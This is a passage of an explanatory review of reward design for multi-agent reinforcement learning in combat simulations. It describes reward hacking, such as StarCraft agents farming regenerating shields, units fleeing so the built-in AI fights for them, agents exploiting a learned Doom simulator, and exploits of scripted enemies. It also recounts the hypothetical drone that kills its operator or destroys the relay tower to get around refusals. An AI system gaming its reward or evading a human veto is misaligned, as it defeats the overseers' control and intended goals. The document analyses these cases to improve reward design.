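| 2 dragoons and 3 zealots | 27 | 39 | 47 | 63 |

COMA's counterfactual comparison added 4 to 10 percentage points. In three of the four battles, most of the improvement over separate critics came from the central critic. With a team of dragoons and zealots, COMA still did worse than a simple rule of advancing and concentrating fire.

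In *Agent Coordination in Air Combat Simulation using Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Källström and Heintz also found that central critics helped. They trained a strike aircraft and an escort that jams enemy radar to maximize a shared reward. With critics that received both aircraft's observations and actions, performance levelled off after about 10,000 episodes. A single-agent method needed more than 40,000 to reach a similar level.

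Later work suggests that explicit credit assignment is less necessary. *Avalon-M1* (2026) cites studies from 2020 and 2022 in which agents that learned from the team reward alone performed as well on StarCraft benchmarks as agents trained with credit-assignment methods. The team-reward agents used PPO, a standard algorithm that limits how much a policy changes in each update, and shared one network. Sharing a network may protect against idleness, because every agent benefits from what any of them learns. In the air-combat experiment of Selmonaj and colleagues, each aircraft type had its own network, so the slower type did not automatically gain its partner's skills.

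### From individual to common reward in OpenAI Five

Designers can also start with mostly individual reward and increase sharing as the agents improve. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes how OpenAI did this with OpenAI Five, the system that beat the world champions at Dota 2, a game between two teams of five heroes. A setting called team spirit, written τ (tau), controlled how much they shared:

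rᵢ = (1 − τ) × ρᵢ + τ × ρ̄,

where ρᵢ is what hero i earned itself and ρ̄ is the team's average. If one hero earns 1 and its team-mates earn nothing, they receive:

| Team spirit τ | Hero that earned the reward | Each team-mate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.76 | 0.06 |
| 0.8 | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

OpenAI wanted agents to maximise the whole team's success, which corresponds to a team spirit (τ) of 1. But lower values made the learning signal less noisy early in training, when heroes were still learning to move and fight. OpenAI raised team spirit from 0.3 to 1 in the main training run. In a second run, it went from 0.3 to 0.8 after about 13 days, and the agents reached the original system's skill before the planned increase to 1. Some rewards, such as 5 for winning, went to every hero from the start, while the penalty of 1 for dying began as an individual one.

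By the same formula, with two agents, adding half of the partner's reward as in the air-combat experiment weights the two rewards in the same proportions as a team spirit of about 0.67. The overall scale differs, but that doesn't change the best policy. Selmonaj and colleagues used this level of sharing from the beginning, more than twice OpenAI's starting value, so their result does not rule out that sharing would have helped if they had introduced it gradually.

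Other designers split the reward by type. Liu and colleagues give the whole team the rewards for winning, losing, kills and deaths, but reward each aircraft separately for aiming, avoiding missiles and staying inside the arena. This gives each aircraft quick feedback on its flying and leaves teammates no reason to compete for kills.

In a reconnaissance task, Källström and Heintz did nearly the reverse. Each of two aircraft earned a reward of 50 for every point it visited itself, and both lost 1 per second until the pair had visited every point. They meant the shared penalty to encourage cooperation, but they trained with a discount factor of γ = 0.95, which limits the penalty's discounted total to 20. An aircraft could still gain by racing its partner to a nearby point instead of heading for a distant one.

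### Seven rewards for knights and archers

In the bachelor's thesis *Emergent Coalitions in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* at Brno University of Technology, Ševčík (2026) compared more ways of dividing reward in the game Knights Archers Zombies, where two knights and two archers defend the bottom of the screen against zombies coming from the top. Ševčík added stronger enemies, experience points, and zombies with shields that only knights can break. The game ends when a zombie gets through, when all the agents die, or after 900 steps.

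The baseline rewards each agent only for its own kills and broken shields, giving 1 for an ordinary zombie and 3 for a boss. Six other rewards modify it. Ševčík trained agents five times on each reward, with the same algorithm and settings.

| Reward | Change from the baseline | Average game length (steps) | How the team played |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survival | Small reward per step for staying alive, larger when more of the team is alive; survivors lose 2 when a team-mate dies | 701 | Knights in front, archers well behind |
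| Shared Reward | Half of each kill reward goes to everyone attacking at that step | 609 | Aggressive knights, archers far behind |
| Coalition | Allies within 200 pixels split a bonus worth 70% of the kill reward | 583 | Compact, mixed group |
| Baseline | None | 556 | Knights usually in front |
| Egalitarian | Penalty for unequal experience; bonus when the least experienced agent makes a kill | 553 | Archers often idle |
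| Zero-Sum | The killer gains an extra 20%, which the others lose | 534 | Much like the baseline |
| Territorial | Bonus for kills in the agent's own half; penalty for leaving it | 432 | Separate zones that broke down |

The reward clearly changed how the agents cooperated. When Ševčík paired archers trained on one reward with knights trained on another, 41 of the 42 combinations did worse than the average of the two original teams. The effect on game length is less certain. Survival did clearly better than the baseline and Territorial clearly worse, but the other differences from the baseline could be due to chance. Survival had an advantage on this measure because it directly rewards agents for staying alive.

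Some cooperation arose even under the baseline. Archers spent only about 5% of their time close to an enemy without a knight nearer to it, although knights received no reward for protecting them. Ševčík attributes this to the game's rules. If the knights die, nobody can break the shields, the zombies get through, and the archers get no more kills. An agent trained only on its own reward can therefore still benefit from keeping its team-mates alive.

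When Ševčík let archers break shields too, Survival fell from 701 to 573 steps, about the same as the baseline, while Shared Reward rose to 668 and became the highest. A way of dividing reward that works in one simulation may therefore do worse in another where units depend on each other differently.

Contribution is also hard to define under Shared Reward. An agent gets a share if it attacks at the moment of a kill, even if its attack hits nothing. Archers had an attack frequency of 0.67 under this reward, compared with 0.27 under Survival, but removing one archer shortened games by only 2 steps on average, whereas removing a knight shortened them by 360. The sharing rule may have encouraged useless attacks, but it cannot be the only reason archers mattered so little, since removing one from a Zero-Sum team shortened games by only 4 steps.

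The thesis leaves some doubt about whether the baseline rewarded agents individually. Its outline of the training algorithm uses a single team reward for all four agents. If the program did the same, the transfers in Zero-Sum would cancel out and leave the baseline reward, which would explain why the two teams played so similarly. But Shared Reward also mostly moves reward from one agent to another, and it gave quite different results. When agents could see the whole map, they lasted 666 steps with Shared Reward and 502 with the baseline. This suggests that the program kept the agents' rewards separate.

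## How have agents collected reward without fighting as intended?

Agents in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge learned to collect reward by repeatedly damaging enemy shields as they regenerated, instead of destroying the enemy. Two research groups observed this, and anyone can calculate what the agents gained from the benchmark's public reward formula.

### Why farming shields paid

*SMAClite* (Michalski, Christianos and Albrecht, 2023) rebuilds the benchmark without the commercial game and copies its default reward. At each step, every agent on the team receives a reward equal to the health and shield points the enemies have just lost. The team also gets 10 for each enemy it kills and 200 for winning. Enemies of the game's Protoss race have a shield that absorbs damage before they lose health, and the shield grows back when nobody has hit them for a while.

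Suppose one enemy is left, with 100 points of health and no shield. The team earns 100 + 10 + 200 = 310 for killing it. If instead they let a 50-point shield grow back and shoot it down again, the team earns 50, and the enemy is no closer to dying. Six cycles earn 300 and seven earn 350, so a team with time for seven earns more by repeating the cycle than by winning.

This comparison assumes that the team has to choose between farming and winning. A team sure it could win later could farm first and kill the enemy just before time ran out, and then even one cycle would increase its total reward (ignoring discounting). But the team would risk waiting too long, and the benchmark counts a time-out as a defeat.

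Discounting discourages farming. Samvelyan and colleagues used γ = 0.99 in all their experiments, so postponing a reward of 310 by one step reduces its discounted value by about 3.1 points. Sparing a single enemy therefore increases the return only if its shield regrows by more than about 3 points per step. Sparing a group is more attractive because several shields can regrow at the same time.

One of the benchmark's scenarios has three Stalkers, which shoot from a distance, against five Zealots, which fight up close. Each Zealot has 100 points of health and a 50-point shield. If no shield regrows, the winning team receives 5 × 150 for damage, 5 × 10 for kills and 200 for the victory, or 1,000 in total. The simulator divides rewards by this total and multiplies them by 20, so the win gives a return of 20. Each fully regrown shield that the team shoots down adds 1 to the return. Michalski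 and colleagues note that returns can exceed 20 for this reason.

A team that strips the shields from all five Zealots but kills none of them gives up 750 of the 1,000 points. It recovers those points if all five shields regrow and are stripped three more times, and after a fourth time it has earned more than it would have by killing the Zealots.

### How the public code scores regrowth

In the cases so far, the regrowth of an enemy's shield did not affect the team's reward until somebody shot the shield down. According to an appendix to *UneVEn*, the default code can reward the regrowth itself. It adds the enemies' losses of health and shield to any kill bonuses, then takes the absolute value of the sum to keep rewards positive. If a shield grows by 5 points in a step when nobody does any damage, the sum is −5 and the team receives +5.

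When an enemy's shield regrows by 50 points and the agents shoot it back down, they can collect a reward of 100, half for each step. To collect the full amount, the agents must all wait at the same time and then all shoot. If one enemy loses 5 points while another regains 5, the changes cancel out and the team gets no reward.

The code also has an optional setting that drops the absolute value and subtracts shield regrowth from the reward. A full cycle of regrowth and damage then gives a net reward of zero. With discounting, the net is slightly negative, because the deduction comes before the reward for shooting the shield down. Potential-based shaping relies on the same kind of cancellation.

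| How the code scores regrowth | Reward for one 50-point cycle | Cycles needed to beat 310 for the last enemy |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores it | 50 | 7 |
| Takes the absolute value (default) | Up to 100 | 4 |
| Subtracts it (optional) | 0 | No number is enough |

The optional setting can also penalise allied losses, with an adjustable weight. *UneVEn* compares it with the default for two learning algorithms and finds little difference on most maps. On some maps the agents did better with the optional setting, even when the weight on allied losses was zero. The paper suggests that the default's absolute value may have held the agents back by rewarding them when enemies recovered.

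It is harder to establish when the default was exploitable. Dharna and colleagues write that the benchmark's developers patched the exploit, but they do not say what changed or in which release. *UneVEn* describes the absolute value as the default in 2020, and agents were still farming shields in an experiment from 2021. That experiment used StarCraft II version 4.10, and the benchmark's original results came from version 4.6.2. WhiRL's *SMAC*, the documentation for the public code, includes a warning that performance is not always comparable between the two. These version numbers refer to the game, not the reward code, so they do not date the patch. The patch may have been only the optional setting, which would have left everyone who used the default exposed.

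The basic formula has stayed in use. *Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the same three terms and the same bonuses. SMAX, a newer benchmark modelled on the StarCraft challenge, still rewards damage at every step by default, according to *Self-Supervised On-Policy Reinforcement Learning via Contrastive Proximal Policy Optimisation* (2026). This kind of reward encourages farming only where enemies can recover.

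### A rising return and a falling win rate

The best evidence of what farming does to results comes from *Off-Policy Correction For Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zawalski, Michalewski and colleagues, 2021), which introduced MA-Trace, an algorithm that collects experience on many processors at once. The researchers trained it ten times on each of the benchmark's 14 scenarios. Its median win rate was at least 78% in 13 of them but zero in the battle between three Stalkers and five Zealots, which three of the comparison algorithms won 98% to 100% of the time.

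In the training run that Zawalski and colleagues show, the MA-Trace agents were soon winning almost every battle. Their average return then rose quickly while their win rate fell and became unstable, because they had abandoned the intended solution for one that earned more reward. Pan and colleagues saw a similar reversal after longer training in Riverraid.

In this scenario, agents can easily switch from winning to farming reward. Stalkers lose to Zealots at close range, so they have to shoot, run away and shoot again, a tactic called kiting. Samvelyan and colleagues say that a winning team must do this for at least 100 steps. Every retreat gives the Zealots' shields time to recover, so agents that have learned to win only have to keep delaying the final shots to farm reward.

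COMA, an older algorithm in the comparison, also had a win rate of zero in this scenario. It won no more than 1% of battles in eight of the other 13 scenarios, so it had probably failed to learn rather than learned to collect reward without fighting as intended. Neither win rate nor return alone is enough to distinguish these two cases, which is a reason to monitor both.

It is unclear why the other algorithms did not discover farming. Zawalski and colleagues trained for up to three days, or about 300 million steps, and acknowledge that MA-Trace needs more experience than its competitors. Longer training may have given MA-Trace more chance to find the loophole, but they did not test this.

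### Letting the game's own AI fight

The StarCraft agents also found a way to win without fighting the battle themselves. Jakob Foerster, one of the benchmark's developers, told Dharna and colleagues that the team saw rewards going up and assumed training was on track. When they watched the agents, they found that the units had learned to run out of the area in which the learning program controlled them. StarCraft's built-in AI then took over and fought the battle fairly well. The developers changed the boundary logic so that the built-in AI could no longer take over.

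Dharna and colleagues place this episode after the shield patch, which suggests that closing one loophole led the agents to the next. According to Foerster's own account, it happened in the first experiments, and these used no reward shaping. The order is uncertain, so the episode is weak evidence that fixing one exploit leads to another.

The absence of shaping matters because it rules out a wrong weight or a poor proxy for victory as the cause. The agents' team won, so a chart of return against win rate would have looked normal. The problem was visible only to someone watching the battles. A sparse reward protects against farming damage, but not against unintended ways to win that the simulator allows.

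The published benchmark blocks other ways for agents to let the game fight for them. In ordinary StarCraft, an idle unit automatically shoots back when attacked, so an agent could earn reward for damage by standing still. To prevent this, Samvelyan and colleagues created copies of the units that never respond automatically and gave them to the learning team. They also let an agent attack only enemies within shooting range. Otherwise, the game's attack command would walk a unit across the map to a distant target, and the agent would not have to learn to approach.

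### Beating the script

Other agents won by exploiting the enemy's script. *SMAC-Hard* (Deng, Yu and colleagues, 2024) examined the script that controls enemy units in the StarCraft challenge. It sends them towards the learning team's starting point, and they attack whatever they notice on the way. If they notice nobody, they get stuck there. In one scenario, where three Stalkers and five Zealots face three Stalkers and six Zealots, many trained teams hide until the enemies are stuck and then kill them one at a time.

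An even simpler case has two marines against one Zealot. The original script makes the Zealot turn towards whichever marine is attacking, so the marines keep it changing direction by taking turns shooting. Deng and colleagues wrote new scripts in which the Zealot keeps chasing one marine, which has to keep running while the other shoots. None of the five algorithms they trained against the new scripts ever won this battle.

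To find out how much agents had learned about fighting in general, Deng and colleagues trained teams against the original script and tested them against the new ones. In 12 of 23 scenarios, none of the four algorithms they tested this way won a battle. The new opponents are also harder, so exploitation doesn't explain the whole drop. A fairer comparison is with teams that trained against the new scripts from the start. The table shows the percentage of battles that two common algorithms, QMIX and MAPPO, won against the new scripts.

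| Scenario | QMIX, trained on new scripts | QMIX, trained on original | MAPPO, trained on new scripts | MAPPO, trained on original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMM (infantry with a healer) | 99 | 0 | 33 | 0 |
| 25 marines a side | 78 | 0 | 46 | 0 |
| 3 Stalkers and 5 Zealots against 3 and 6 | 0 | 0 | 16 | 0 |
| 3 Stalkers against 5 Zealots | 34 | 53 | 94 | 54 |

In the first two scenarios, QMIX could clearly learn to beat the new opponents, but what it had learned from the original script was useless against them. The third scenario, where agents hide, is weaker evidence because even direct training achieved little. In the last scenario, QMIX did better when trained on the original script. Deng and colleagues explain that a team can win this battle only by kiting, which works against any Zealot that chases.

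*SMACv2* (2022) reports that a policy that observes only how many steps have passed performs well in many of the original SMAC scenarios. This is an even more extreme dependence on the setup, because the team succeeds by following a memorized sequence of moves without responding to the enemy.

Whether hiding from a scripted enemy counts as gaming is debatable, because ambushes are a real tactic. Zawalski and colleagues present a similar one as a discovery. Six Zealots face 24 smaller enemies on a map with a narrow passage, which the benchmark's designers expected the team to block. Agents trained with MA-Trace instead sent one or two Zealots to draw most of the enemies away and die. The others hid in a corner, waited until the enemies had settled at the far end of the map, and attacked from behind. The team won 91% of these battles.

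Two features of the setup made the plan attractive. The enemies stop and wait when they run out of targets, which a competent opponent would not do. The default reward also does not penalise allied deaths, so when an agent is sacrificed, the team loses only the damage it could have done later. The plan is a legitimate win for someone comparing algorithms, but an analyst looking for courses of action would need to know about both features before taking it seriously.

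### Monsters that never fire

Some agents train in a simulator that is a neural network. This can be much faster than running the original program, but it introduces a new kind of error that agents can exploit. The standard example is a 2018 experiment by Ha and Schmidhuber, which Dharna and colleagues also recount. It used VizDoom, a research version of Doom, in a scenario where monsters throw fireballs and the agent must survive as long as possible.

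Ha and Schmidhuber trained one network to compress each image from the game into a short list of numbers, and another to predict how those numbers would change after each action. They then trained a small controller entirely inside the imitation of the game that these two networks generated. In their first experiments, the controller found a way of moving that kept the monsters from firing during some episodes. When a fireball began to form, the controller's movements made it disappear.

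The controller could see the internal memory of the prediction network, which Ha and Schmidhuber compare to giving a player access to the memory of the game engine. It could learn which movements pushed the network into states where its predictions were wrong. Nothing like this is possible in Doom itself. An agent that received only the images would have struggled more to find these movements, though the errors would still have been there.

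In the most predictable version of the imitation, the agent survived for nearly 2,100 steps, the maximum length of an episode. In the real game, it survived for about 190, slightly fewer than an agent that moved at random. The imitation therefore fits the formal definition of an exploitable model given earlier, because the trained policy scored far above random movement in the imitation but slightly below it in the real game.

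Ha and Schmidhuber added randomness to the imitation's predictions so that the same trick no longer worked every time. At a well-chosen level of randomness, the agent survived for about 920 steps in the imitation and about 1,090 in the real game. The imitation was now harder than the game, so its errors no longer inflated the agent's survival time. Too much randomness lowered both figures.

In this experiment, the agent scored highest in the learned simulator when it performed worst in the original one. A designer who trains combat agents in a learned simulator therefore has to keep testing them in the original.

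### Head-on shots in the AlphaDogfight Trials

In August 2020, DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, held the final of its AlphaDogfight Trials. Eight teams entered agents that flew simulated F-16 fighters in one-on-one gunfights. The winning agent, from the small company Heron Systems, then beat an experienced F-16 pilot five fights to none.

Heron's agent often flew straight at its opponent and fired as the two aircraft closed. US Air Force training rules forbid gun attacks from the front and require aircraft to stay at least 500 feet apart, because a small mistake at such closing speeds can kill both pilots. The human pilot had flown under these rules for years, but they were not part of the agent's training.

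The contest scored agents on damage and survival. An agent won by wearing down its opponent's health with a simulated gun, which did damage while the opponent was inside a narrow cone in front of the aircraft, between 500 and 3,000 feet away. Aircraft also had to stay above a minimum altitude. The scoring did not penalise frontal attacks. Each team chose its own training reward, but a team that penalised these attacks would have put itself at a disadvantage.

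A head-on pass puts both aircraft in each other's line of fire, so it favours whichever side aims better. The agents received the opponent's exact position and could make tiny corrections many times a second, so they were likely to beat a human in an exchange that a pilot would consider reckless. If both sides aimed equally well, neither would have much advantage, as with the agents of Selmonaj and colleagues that shot each other down head-on.

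Heron's agent played within the rules of the contest. DARPA asked for agents that could win a simulated gunfight, and the agent did so without exploiting a bug or a poor proxy for winning. The same behavior would have been specification gaming if the agent had been meant as a sparring partner for student pilots, because the intended objective would then have included the omitted training rules. The score against the human pilot shows that the agent was better at the contest as DARPA defined it, and part of its advantage came from a kind of attack that pilots learn to avoid.

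Another team's agents often hit the altitude floor, which is a different problem because flying too low doesn't help win a gunfight. They probably had not learned to pull out of a dive in time, or their training reward penalized hitting the floor too little compared with what it gave for a good firing position.

The missing rules became important when agents moved to real aircraft. DARPA's follow-on programme, Air Combat Evolution, put them in control of the X-62A, a modified F-16, in December 2022. In September 2023 the aircraft flew practice dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. DARPA said in April 2024 that the two aircraft had come within 2,000 feet of each other at a combined speed of 1,200 miles per hour. The agents had to follow the safety rules that apply to human pilots. Safety pilots sat in the X-62A, ready to take over, but DARPA reported that they never had to during the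 dogfights.

As another precaution, Saab and the defence company Helsing left the decision to fire to the pilot when Helsing's agent Centaur flew a Gripen E fighter in exercises at long range in 2025. The agent manoeuvred the aircraft and signalled when to fire. A flaw in its reward could still lead to bad advice or a bad position, but could not release a weapon without a human decision.

Neither programme has published the reward weights behind these flights, so it is unclear whether the agents obeyed the separation rules because training penalised violations, because separate software blocked dangerous commands, or both. The difference would matter if somebody later removed the software, since an agent that had relied on it might never have learned to keep its distance.

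### The drone that attacks its operator

The best-known story about a misbehaving combat agent describes an event that never happened. In May 2023, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, then the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, spoke at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London. According to the society's summary, Hamilton described a simulated drone that earned points for destroying anti-aircraft missile sites but needed a human operator's approval for each strike. When the operator refused, the drone killed the operator. After its trainers deducted points for this, it destroyed the communications tower that the operator used to send the refusals.

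News outlets around the world reported this as a test result. The Air Force denied running any such simulation, and Hamilton told the society that he had misspoken. The story was a thought experiment from outside the military. Hamilton added that the Air Force would not need to run the experiment to see that the outcome was plausible.

The story does illustrate how a reward can leave a loophole open. Suppose there are ten missile sites, each worth 1 point, and the operator forbids four of the strikes. The drone's options would be:

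| What the drone does | Without a penalty for killing the operator | With a penalty of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Obeys the operator | 6 | 6 |
| Kills the operator, then destroys every site | 10 | 5 |
| Destroys the tower, then destroys every site | 10 | 10 |

Any penalty above 4 means the drone loses reward overall by killing the operator, but it doesn't discourage the drone from attacking the tower. If attacking the tower were penalized too, the drone would still have a reason to look for another way to miss the message, such as flying out of radio range.

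The story works only if the drone earns points for strikes that nobody approved, so that silence counts as permission. If it earned points only for approved strikes, killing the operator or destroying the tower would leave it with 0 points instead of 6. Rewarding only approved strikes is therefore a better fix than adding a penalty for each new form of disobedience. The designer would still have to make sure that the drone could not forge an approval.

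The story is not evidence that a trained agent would behave this way, because it involved no simulator, learning algorithm or training runs. A reinforcement learning agent would have to discover the strategy by trial and error, which it could do only if the simulator included an operator and a tower, let the drone attack them, and stopped the operator's refusals once either was destroyed. Many combat simulators, including the StarCraft challenge, do not let agents attack their own side.

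## Can intermediate rewards be added without changing the best policy?

Designers can add intermediate rewards without changing the best policy if they pay them as the change in some function of the state. Ng, Harada and Russell proved this for a single learning agent in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations* (1999). The designer picks a function Φ (phi), known as the potential, which gives every state of the battle a number. When the battle moves from state s to state s′, the agent receives its original reward plus

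F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor used in training. Φ can be any function of the state. A bad choice may slow learning down, but the best policy stays the same.

Ng and colleagues also proved that an added reward without this form can change the best policy in some environments. They traced several well-known bugs in shaped rewards to terms that lacked this form. Such a term may be harmless in a particular simulator, but the designer would have to show that separately.

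### Why the added rewards cancel

Take an episode of three steps that passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and s₃. After discounting, the added rewards are:

- Step 1: γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)
- Step 2: γ × [γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] = γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)
- Step 3: γ² × [γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂)

Each step adds a term that the next step subtracts, so the sum is γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀). Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, does the same calculation for an episode of N steps. If G is the original return, the shaped return is

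G′ = G + γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀).

The agent does not influence the starting state, so Φ(s₀) is the same for every policy. If Φ is zero in the final state, shaping lowers every policy's return by the same amount, so the ranking of policies stays the same.

The agent still benefits during training because it gets feedback at every step. Ideally, Φ would be the expected return from each state under the best policy. Designers don't know that function before training, so they use rough substitutes such as the enemy's remaining health.

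### Repairing the damage reward

To stop StarCraft agents from profiting by repeatedly damaging shields that regenerate, Φ can be set to minus the total health and shields of all enemies. The table shows the added reward for one enemy with 100 health points and 50 shield points, treating each event as a single step.

| Event | Φ before | Φ after | Added reward, γ = 1 | Added reward, γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
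| Agents strip the shield | −150 | −100 | +50 | +51 |
| Shield grows back | −100 | −150 | −50 | −48.5 |
| Nothing happens, shield full | −150 | −150 | 0 | +1.5 |
| Agents kill the enemy from full health | −150 | 0 | +150 | +150 |

With γ = 1, agents earn nothing from a cycle of stripping and regrowth. With γ = 0.99, they earn 51 − 0.99 × 48.5, or about 2.99. But they would earn exactly as much by doing nothing for two steps (1.5 + 0.99 × 1.5), so they have no reason to repeat the cycle.

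Discounting offsets the 1.5 points per step for an untouched enemy, because a later kill counts for less. The added rewards have a discounted total of 150 whether the agents kill the enemy on the first step or the hundredth, so they give the agents no reason to leave it alive.

The original reward then determines what the agents should do. If the designers keep the benchmark's 10 points for a kill and 200 for winning, and rewards aren't discounted, killing the last enemy earns 210 points more than farming its shield, however many farming cycles the agents have time for.

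The benchmark's optional setting, which subtracts regrowth from the reward, comes close to this repair. It lacks the factor γ, and Grześ shows that the general guarantee fails without it. The difference is easy to calculate:

Φ(s′) − Φ(s) = [γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (1 − γ)Φ(s′).

With γ = 0.99, the last term subtracts 1% of the enemies' remaining health and shields from the reward at each step. Against five Zealots at full strength, that is 7.5 points per step before the simulator scales the reward. This encourages the team to kill enemies sooner, which the designers may well want, but it changes the objective.

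### What happens at the end of an episode

The guarantee also requires Φ to be zero in the state where an episode ends. Grześ gives an example with two possible final states. One has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the other has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. An agent that arrives from a state with zero potential should choose the reward of 100. But with shaping and γ = 0.99, it gets 990 for the wrong choice and 109.9 for the right one.

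In combat, the condition is easiest to miss when a battle runs out of time. Suppose five Zealots have 750 points of health and shields between them, winning is worth 200, and nothing else counts. A cautious plan always wears them down to 150 points but never wins. A bold plan wins half the time and otherwise loses with 600 points of enemy health and shields remaining. With γ = 1, the average returns are:

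| Plan | Original reward | Shaped, Φ left unchanged at the end | Shaped, Φ set to zero at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 0 | 600 | 750 |
| Bold | 100 | 550 | 850 |

If the designer forgets to reset Φ, the cautious plan scores higher than the bold plan, although it never wins. Resetting Φ restores the bold plan's 100-point advantage.

When time runs out, the reset gives the agents one point for every point of health or shield the enemies have left. These points only make up for the damage reward the agents did not earn earlier. A designer who doesn't want to give them probably wants damage to count in its own right, and should then include it in the original reward. A state needs zero potential only in episodes that end there, and can keep its usual potential in others.

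The same condition explains why a time penalty can make an early death attractive. A constant potential of c/(γ − 1) would give an agent a constant reward c per step. For the penalty of 0.005 per step in MAgent2's Battle game, with γ = 0.99, that potential is 0.5. Setting the potential to zero at the end would subtract 0.5 on the last step, so an agent could not avoid the remaining time penalties by dying. But the total would then be the same for every episode, so the penalty would no longer encourage agents to hurry.

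### Several agents learning at once

With several agents, the best policy for one depends on what the others do, so the guarantee applies to Nash equilibria. A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one for each agent, in which no agent can increase its return by changing only its own policy. Devlin and Kudenko (2011) proved in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems* that potential-based shaping leaves these equilibria unchanged.

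The proof holds the other agents' policies fixed. Shaping then changes agent i's return by −Φ(s₀) whatever agent i does, so its best response stays the same. Since this is true of every agent, the equilibria stay the same too. Lu, Schwartz and Givigi independently proved in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (2011) that this holds even when each agent has its own potential. A strike aircraft and its escort could therefore receive different intermediate rewards.

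Shaping can still affect which equilibrium the agents reach. Devlin and Kudenko show that, in common value-learning methods, it has the same effect as adding Φ to an agent's initial estimate of each state's value. The agent is more likely to explore states with high initial estimates. Its team-mates then have different experiences and may learn different policies.

They demonstrated this in a small game for two agents. One agent chooses between a safe route, which earns both agents 9, and a risky one. On the risky route, both agents earn 10 if they choose the same action and lose 10 if they choose different ones. A pair of aircraft faces a similar choice if an attack works only when both commit to it. Devlin and Kudenko trained the agents 100 times with each kind of added reward:

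| Added reward | What the agents learned |
|---|---|
| None | The risky route with matching actions, 72% of the time |
| Potential-based, favouring matching actions | The risky route with matching actions, 100% of the time |
| Potential-based, favouring different actions | The safe route |
| Bonuses without the potential-based form, including 30 for different actions | The risky route with different actions |

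The misleading potential made the agents settle for 9 instead of 10, but it did not lead them to choose mismatched actions, which are not an equilibrium of the original game. The bonus of 30 did, because it turned the loss of 10 for mismatching into a gain of 20. So a potential-based reward can lead to a worse result in a team battle, but only one that the agents could also have reached without shaping.

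Grześ uses the same game to show that the condition on the final state matters here too. Suppose the game stops as soon as the agents earn their reward, and choosing different actions leads to a final state with a potential of 30. Without discounting, agents that choose different actions again earn −10 + 30 = 20, so choosing different actions becomes an equilibrium.

Abboud and Gal (2026) show in *ARMS* that a neural network can also learn intermediate rewards from the sparse reward without changing the equilibria, provided the learned reward ranks every pair of episodes in the same order as the sparse one. Their theorem assumes that the environment is deterministic, which rules out most combat simulators.

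Suppose a loss is worth −1, a draw 0 and a win 1, and the learned reward raises a draw to 0.9. The outcomes keep the same ranking, but a tactic that wins 75% of battles and loses the rest averages 0.5, which is better than a guaranteed draw under the original reward and worse under the learned one. Abboud and Gal tested their method on agents finding paths across a grid, and did not test whether this problem arises in combat.

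### Why penalties for dead allies are different

Potential-based shaping preserves the best policy under the original reward, including any flaws caused by mistakes in that reward. If the original reward lets one enemy kill offset the death of one ally, the best policy under the shaped reward will still allow that trade. Shaping also doesn't close loopholes in the simulator. The StarCraft units that let the game's built-in AI fight for them trained without shaping.

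A friendly-fire penalty is usually meant to change the best policy, so it belongs in the original reward. Suppose a designer made it potential-based by setting Φ to −2 times the number of dead allies. With γ = 1, an agent would lose 2 when it killed an ally and get the 2 back at the end of the episode, when Φ returned to zero. The penalty might still help the agent learn to keep its allies alive, but only if the original reward already gave it a reason to.

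The same thing happens with ammunition. If Φ is 0.1 times the number of rounds left, each shot subtracts 0.1, and the end of the episode subtracts another 0.1 for each unused round. An agent that starts with 200 rounds loses 20 in total whether it fires all of them or none. A designer who wants to save ammunition therefore needs an ordinary penalty and has to choose its size, which the theorem does not determine.

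### Do combat rewards meet the conditions?

Some published rewards use the name without meeting the conditions. Fu and Yang (2026), in *Intent-Context Synergy Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous UAV Decision-Making in Air Combat*, train an unarmed drone to reach a target while avoiding five hostile drones. They describe one of their terms as potential-based:

−λ × (dₜ − dₜ₋₁),

where dₜ is the distance to the target at step t and λ is a weight. This is the change in the potential −λd, but without the factor γ, and they train with γ = 0.99. They also state no condition on the potential at the end of an episode.

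The missing factor makes waiting less attractive. When the drone stays 5 km from the target, the printed formula gives it nothing, whereas the correct one would give it 0.01 × 5 km × λ per step, as much as for flying 50 metres closer. Without that reward, progress is worth less if the drone waits, because later rewards are discounted. In one of Fu and Yang's examples, the drone still waits for two enemies to leave, so the missing factor did not rule out waiting. But it could make the drone take more risks than the original reward would justify.

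The end of the episode could have a larger effect, because a drone that gets close to its target before an enemy stops it keeps the reward for its progress. Fu and Yang don't give values for λ or the penalty for failure, so readers can't calculate how much risk this would make worthwhile. Their full system reached the target in 88% of tests, but none of their comparisons isolates the effect of the distance reward.

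Selmonaj and colleagues also leave γ out of the distance reward for their three-dimensional defend policy, and the aircraft keeps any net gain from that reward when the episode ends. Distance therefore becomes part of the objective, which designers of a defensive policy may want.

*Reward Shaping for Improved Learning in Real-time Strategy Game Play* (Kliem and Dasgupta, 2023) departs further from the theorem. It describes training a simulated marine robot to defend a flag at the US Naval Research Laboratory. The paper cites the potential-based formula, but the rewards it lists depend on the robot's current distance from its opponent or the boundary, or on its action. A robot can collect such a reward again at every step without its situation changing.

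One of these rewards gave the robot 0.5 for each step it remained stopped, to save energy. Against an attacker that dodged, the robot stopped very often and scored 50 to 60% lower. Kliem and Dasgupta wanted energy use to count as an extra objective, so the change in behaviour was partly intended. With a potential-based reward, stopping would have been the best choice only if it was already the best choice without that reward.

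Their rewards for tagging the opponent and avoiding the boundary also interfered with each other. When they combined the two, the robot often left the field while chasing its opponent, and they had to make the boundary reward about twice as large as the tagging reward. Combining potential-based terms can't change the best policy, since the sum of two potentials is itself a potential. But it can still slow learning, so the interference alone does not show that the best policy had changed.

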